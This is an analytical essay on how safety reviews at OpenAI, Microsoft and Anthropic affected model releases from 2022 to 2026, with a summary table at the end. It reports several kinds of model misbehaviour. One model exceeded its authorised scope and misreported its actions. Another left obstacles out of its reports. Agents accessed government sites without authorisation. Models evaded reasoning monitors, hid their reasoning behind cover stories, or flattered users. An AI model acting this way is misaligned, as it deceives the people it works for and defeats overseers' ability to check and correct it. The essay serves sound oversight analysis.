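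OpenAI's directors learned of the missing approval by chance. An employee mentioned it to one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting, according to *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's book about Sam Altman. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one.

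The safety board had the authority to stop a release, but only if someone submitted it for review. Microsoft's engineers had the model and could release it to users without asking the board. It would have helped to have a system that won't run a new model for outside users until the board enters a key. One privacy champion described automated checks that similarly block insecure code.

The central fact is almost certain, because Microsoft admitted it after first denying it. The claim that the board did nothing afterwards rests mainly on the word of Kokotajlo, who was not a board member.

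### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI's Preparedness team was a central unit, but it did not control the timetable. The team had about a week to test GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024, according to *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* (Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski, Washington Post, 2024). OpenAI's leaders had already set the launch date, and staff had received launch party invitations before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one employee said.

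OpenAI told the newspaper that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the Preparedness team said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that this was not the best way to do them and the company was rethinking its approach.

The company has also described much longer testing. In a report reproduced in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI wrote that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before launch. Both accounts can be true, because outsiders can look for problems while a model is still in training, but the final tests have to wait until it is nearly finished. If training overruns by two weeks and the launch date stays the same, there are two fewer weeks for the final tests.

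In August 2024 OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card, its account of the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI rated the model's overall risk as medium because of how persuasive the model's writing was. Medium was the highest rating at which OpenAI's rules then allowed a release. With more time, OpenAI would probably still have released the model, but its staff had little opportunity to check whether that was the right decision.

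The employees who spoke to the newspaper were anonymous, and they complained about the process but did not say that GPT-4o was too dangerous to release. Nobody is on record as having asked for a delay and been refused. Managers may not have needed to overrule anyone, because people may not ask for a delay when they know that a launch party is already arranged.

### The update that flattered its users

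On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The model praised bad ideas, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced users' anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. The update did well on the company's automated tests, and people seemed to prefer it in a trial with a small share of users.

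Some of OpenAI's expert testers, experienced model designers who spent time talking to each new model before launch, thought the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off. But they had not identified flattery as the problem, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for it. The update had good scores, and OpenAI chose to launch it despite the testers' unease. The company later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

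The case resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which a worker neglects tasks her employer can't measure. OpenAI measured users' approval but not flattery. The testers did speak up, so they didn't need a separate reporting line to protect them. They needed either a better test or a rule that gave weight to expert judgement when no test existed.

OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a launch. Expert judgement could be grounds for doing so even if the trial with users looked good. Someone would have to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, and some users could choose to try updates early and comment on them.

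OpenAI did not say who made the decision or how forcefully the testers objected. Its account is good evidence that they did object, because the company had no reason to invent a warning it had ignored.

### GPT-6 Astra and the summer of 2026

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models were far more capable, and the company had just put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a research executive. Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to pause much of its model development for two weeks.

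On August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company slowed the release, expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On September 1 it announced that the model had reached the critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), Glaese told reporters that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws "without a person guiding each step".

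OpenAI released the model on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed and says the company had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful hacking. The company limited the most powerful hacking tools to selected users.

An executive responsible for research presented the most serious danger rating OpenAI had given one of its own models. This is some evidence against capture, although calling a model dangerously capable also advertises it. OpenAI still released Astra, but the rating changed how it did so and probably when.

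### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On September 28 it confirmed it would not release the new model, after the Wall Street Journal reported the decision. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within what users had authorised and on tests of whether it reported its actions accurately. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the model sometimes went beyond its task without checking back for further directions. The two problems are worse together, because a user who gets a false report is less likely to notice that the model did something it shouldn't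 have.

Jain said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which customers want, but the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. This persistence made the model both more useful and more dangerous, so a product manager and a safety specialist could look at the same results and disagree about whether it had improved.

Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributed the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. It quoted Jain but did not name who made the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders make that decision.

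Safety staff answered to a research executive by then, and the company still cancelled a launch within days of its planned month. That counts against any claim that this structure prevents safety staff from blocking a launch. But a veto matters most when the people in charge want to go ahead, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Glaese or Altman did. If they agreed with the researchers at once, the case shows that safety evidence could reach and persuade them, but not that Jain could have won an argument with them.

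OpenAI also had strong reasons to be careful that were unrelated to its reporting lines. The week before, it had disclosed that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. It had then paused training of its most advanced models until it was "confident that we have additional safeguards". Another badly behaved model would have been very embarrassing that week, because the day after the announcement technology executives were due to meet President Trump at the White House and Altman was due to speak at OpenAI's annual developer conference.

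The most plausible explanation for OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is that the test results gave it a reason to stop and the summer's incidents made its leaders more willing to accept that reason. Outside pressure alone does not explain the decision, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only 25 days earlier, when the Hugging Face break-in was even more recent. The most obvious difference between the two models is their test results. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as the model before it in a simulation that used more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra.

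The delay also caused fairly little disruption. Customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, and the next version arrived on November 17, about two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out. An objection to a flagship model would be a harder test if OpenAI had no replacement for it.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit but argued that a private company should not make such decisions alone. The US government already has some influence over releases. At its request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6, an earlier model, to a small group of trusted partners, though a request still leaves the company to judge its own test results.

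### How GPT-6.2 Astra passed

The Associated Press called the September decision a delay, while AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI would not release the model at all. OpenAI went on with another model in the same series, GPT-6.1 Terra, and published test results for it on October 26. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users.

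GPT-6.2 Astra followed three weeks later. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers and users intend. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, a problem the card covers in a section called "Blocker Deception". For example, a model might fix a bug, find that it can't run the tests, and tell the user only that the bug is fixed.

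This fault resembles one of those that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It may have been milder or rarer in the new model, which had not declined on most of the other tests. OpenAI also says it applied its strongest safeguards yet. But outsiders would need the scores for all three models on the same tests to tell whether the company had fixed the problem or accepted more of it.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) was unimpressed by the comparison with GPT-6 Astra, which he already considered badly aligned. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes an unchanged score to mean that the developer is losing ground. Comparing each model with the last one can also hide a gradual decline. If a company tolerates a 10% rise in some kind of misbehaviour with every release, the rate will have almost doubled after seven releases, even though no single model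 looked much worse than its predecessor.

The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. In some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these results, but they mean that reviewers were approving a more capable model on less reliable evidence, a problem that changing whom they report to would not solve.

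### Anthropic's restricted release and delayed training

Anthropic restricted a model before OpenAI did. In April 2026, under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. The company cited a leap in the model's hacking ability. No internal objection is on public record, so the case is an example of a review leading to caution rather than an employee persuading the company to limit a release.

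The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure how much the model helped people find them. The first finding alone justifies some caution, since a criminal who can quickly exploit known flaws does not need to discover new ones.

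A restricted launch can also be good for business, because customers take it as a sign that the model is unusually powerful. In June, after about two months of restriction, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Futurum Group noted that by September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all reserved their models' strongest hacking abilities for vetted users.

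Anthropic was more reluctant than OpenAI to pause development. When OpenAI announced a pause in August, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kinds of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on November 30 Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. He also said Anthropic would not generally release new frontier models until its filters against misuse had improved.

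The delay came before the model existed, when waiting can still prevent accidents during training and testing. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. It is unusually clear who took responsibility, because the chief executive announced and explained the decision in his own name. But the delay was voluntary, and Anthropic's policy no longer has a fixed rule that would stop him from restarting training.

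The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research in the meantime. The delay could still be worthwhile if the company uses the time to make the model harder to steal or easier to control.

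### Models that never leave the company

Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that either company can safely release its strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the companies. They said that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that some models had hidden their reasoning or invented a cover story for it. Some sources thought the problems were fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives were out of touch with how serious the risks had become.

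The article can't show what share of the staff agree, because the sources were anonymous and a reporter who looks for worried employees will find some. Still, two dozen is a lot of people to risk talking.

One proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the company and sell products based on them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company had delayed pretraining to allow for more security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. The Hugging Face break-in strongly supports Anthropic's point, since one of the models involved was unreleased. OpenAI later deactivated that model (Fortune, 2026), but it had already attacked another company.

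A review just before launch misses models that a company uses internally but never releases. If release requires months of tests and internal use requires none, the review could also give the company a reason to keep its most dangerous models in-house, where fewer people will examine them.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for any model that reaches the critical level during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. But someone has to decide whether a model has reached that level. In July, several outside experts argued that the models behind the Hugging Face break-in appeared to have reached it, according to Nolan (2026) in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, thought the models had crossed the threshold but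 accepted that the threshold's wording left room for dispute.

There was a similar argument in February, when critics said OpenAI had skipped the safeguards its framework required for heavy internal use of a model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability. A company's interpretation of its own threshold is very hard to contradict when only its staff can use the model.

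OpenAI has since moved some of its reviews earlier. With GPT-6 Astra, it introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before employees can use it, along with stricter isolation and monitoring of everything the model does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate controls for research, internal use and public release. Anthropic is trying a simpler method and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

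These measures treat the company's own researchers as customers, which makes the reviewer's position more awkward. Safety staff who delay a public release hold up the sales team, but those who delay internal use hold up the researchers, and at OpenAI safety staff work under a research executive. The worry about placing safety under research is therefore stronger for internal models than for public ones, and GPT-6.1 Astra does not address it.

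Mistakes in internal models are also less likely to be noticed. Ordinary users noticed the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but only employees can complain about an internal model, and they may depend on it to meet their deadlines. Outside evaluators could partly replace the public if they had access to these models, but METR reviewed Anthropic's August report without using Anthropic's unreleased models.

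### What best explains the results

A safety team's place on the organisation chart predicts these results poorly. Microsoft bypassed the Deployment Safety Board, a central body with the power to refuse approval. Preparedness, a central technical team, got one week for testing. OpenAI launched the 2025 update despite doubts from people who worked closely with the models. The clearest case of a company cancelling a release over safety came after OpenAI had folded its safety teams into research.

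A gap in organizational structure explains Microsoft's test in India, where nothing forced the company to wait for approval. Leadership best explains the release of GPT-4o in 2024, because managers had set the release date before testers had any results. It also best explains Anthropic's delayed pretraining, which Amodei presented as a choice.

The quality of the evidence made the most difference to OpenAI's decisions about the 2025 update and GPT-6.1 Astra. In 2025 the testers had a feeling they could not quantify, while in 2026 the safety staff could point to two kinds of test on which the model had got worse. OpenAI's promise after the first case to let bad behaviour block a launch may have helped in the second. But incidents and public attention had also changed how much a bad launch would harm the company, and one case on each side is too few to separate these influences.

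OpenAI reversed the 2025 update because users complained. Outside pressure probably also made the company more cautious throughout the summer of 2026. If so, its caution may fade as people forget the incidents. None of the companies has yet permanently given up an important product because its safety staff objected, and most of the delays lasted weeks.

The public also hears about an unrepresentative set of objections. Suppose safety staff at several companies object to 40 releases. The companies hold back ten of the models and announce all ten decisions. They release the other 30, and outsiders learn about only three of those objections, after somebody resigns or the model fails. The public would see objections succeed in ten of 13 cases, or 77%, when the true rate was 25%. Outsiders also don't hear about objections that engineers settle by fixing the problem, which makes safety staff look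 less influential than they are.

| Decision | Who objected or reviewed, and where they sat | Who decided | What happened | How well documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | An OpenAI employee told a director; the joint safety board had not reviewed the model | Microsoft | The test went ahead, and the board approved it afterwards | Well: Microsoft confirmed it after a denial |
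| GPT-4o launch, May 2024 | Staff complained about the rushed tests by Preparedness, a central team | OpenAI's leaders, who set the date first | OpenAI launched on time after about a week of final tests | Fairly well: anonymous staff, partly confirmed by a team member |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Expert testers who worked closely with the models | OpenAI; no individual named | OpenAI launched the update, then began to withdraw it three days later | Well: OpenAI's own account |
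| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No objector on record; Anthropic judged the model's hacking ability | Anthropic | Only selected organisations got access | Well for the restriction, poorly for the internal debate |
| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | OpenAI's internal evaluators | OpenAI; no individual named | OpenAI slowed the release, then launched with extra safeguards | Fairly well: company statements and press briefings |
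| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Researchers and safety staff, under a research executive | OpenAI; no individual named | OpenAI cancelled the October release | Well for the test results in outline, poorly for who argued what |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | OpenAI's internal evaluators | OpenAI; no individual named | OpenAI released it despite less complete reporting of obstacles | Well: published system card |
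| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | No specific objector on record; some staff had wider doubts | Announced by Dario Amodei, the chief executive | Pretraining moved back at least six weeks, to January | Well for the decision, poorly for the internal debate |
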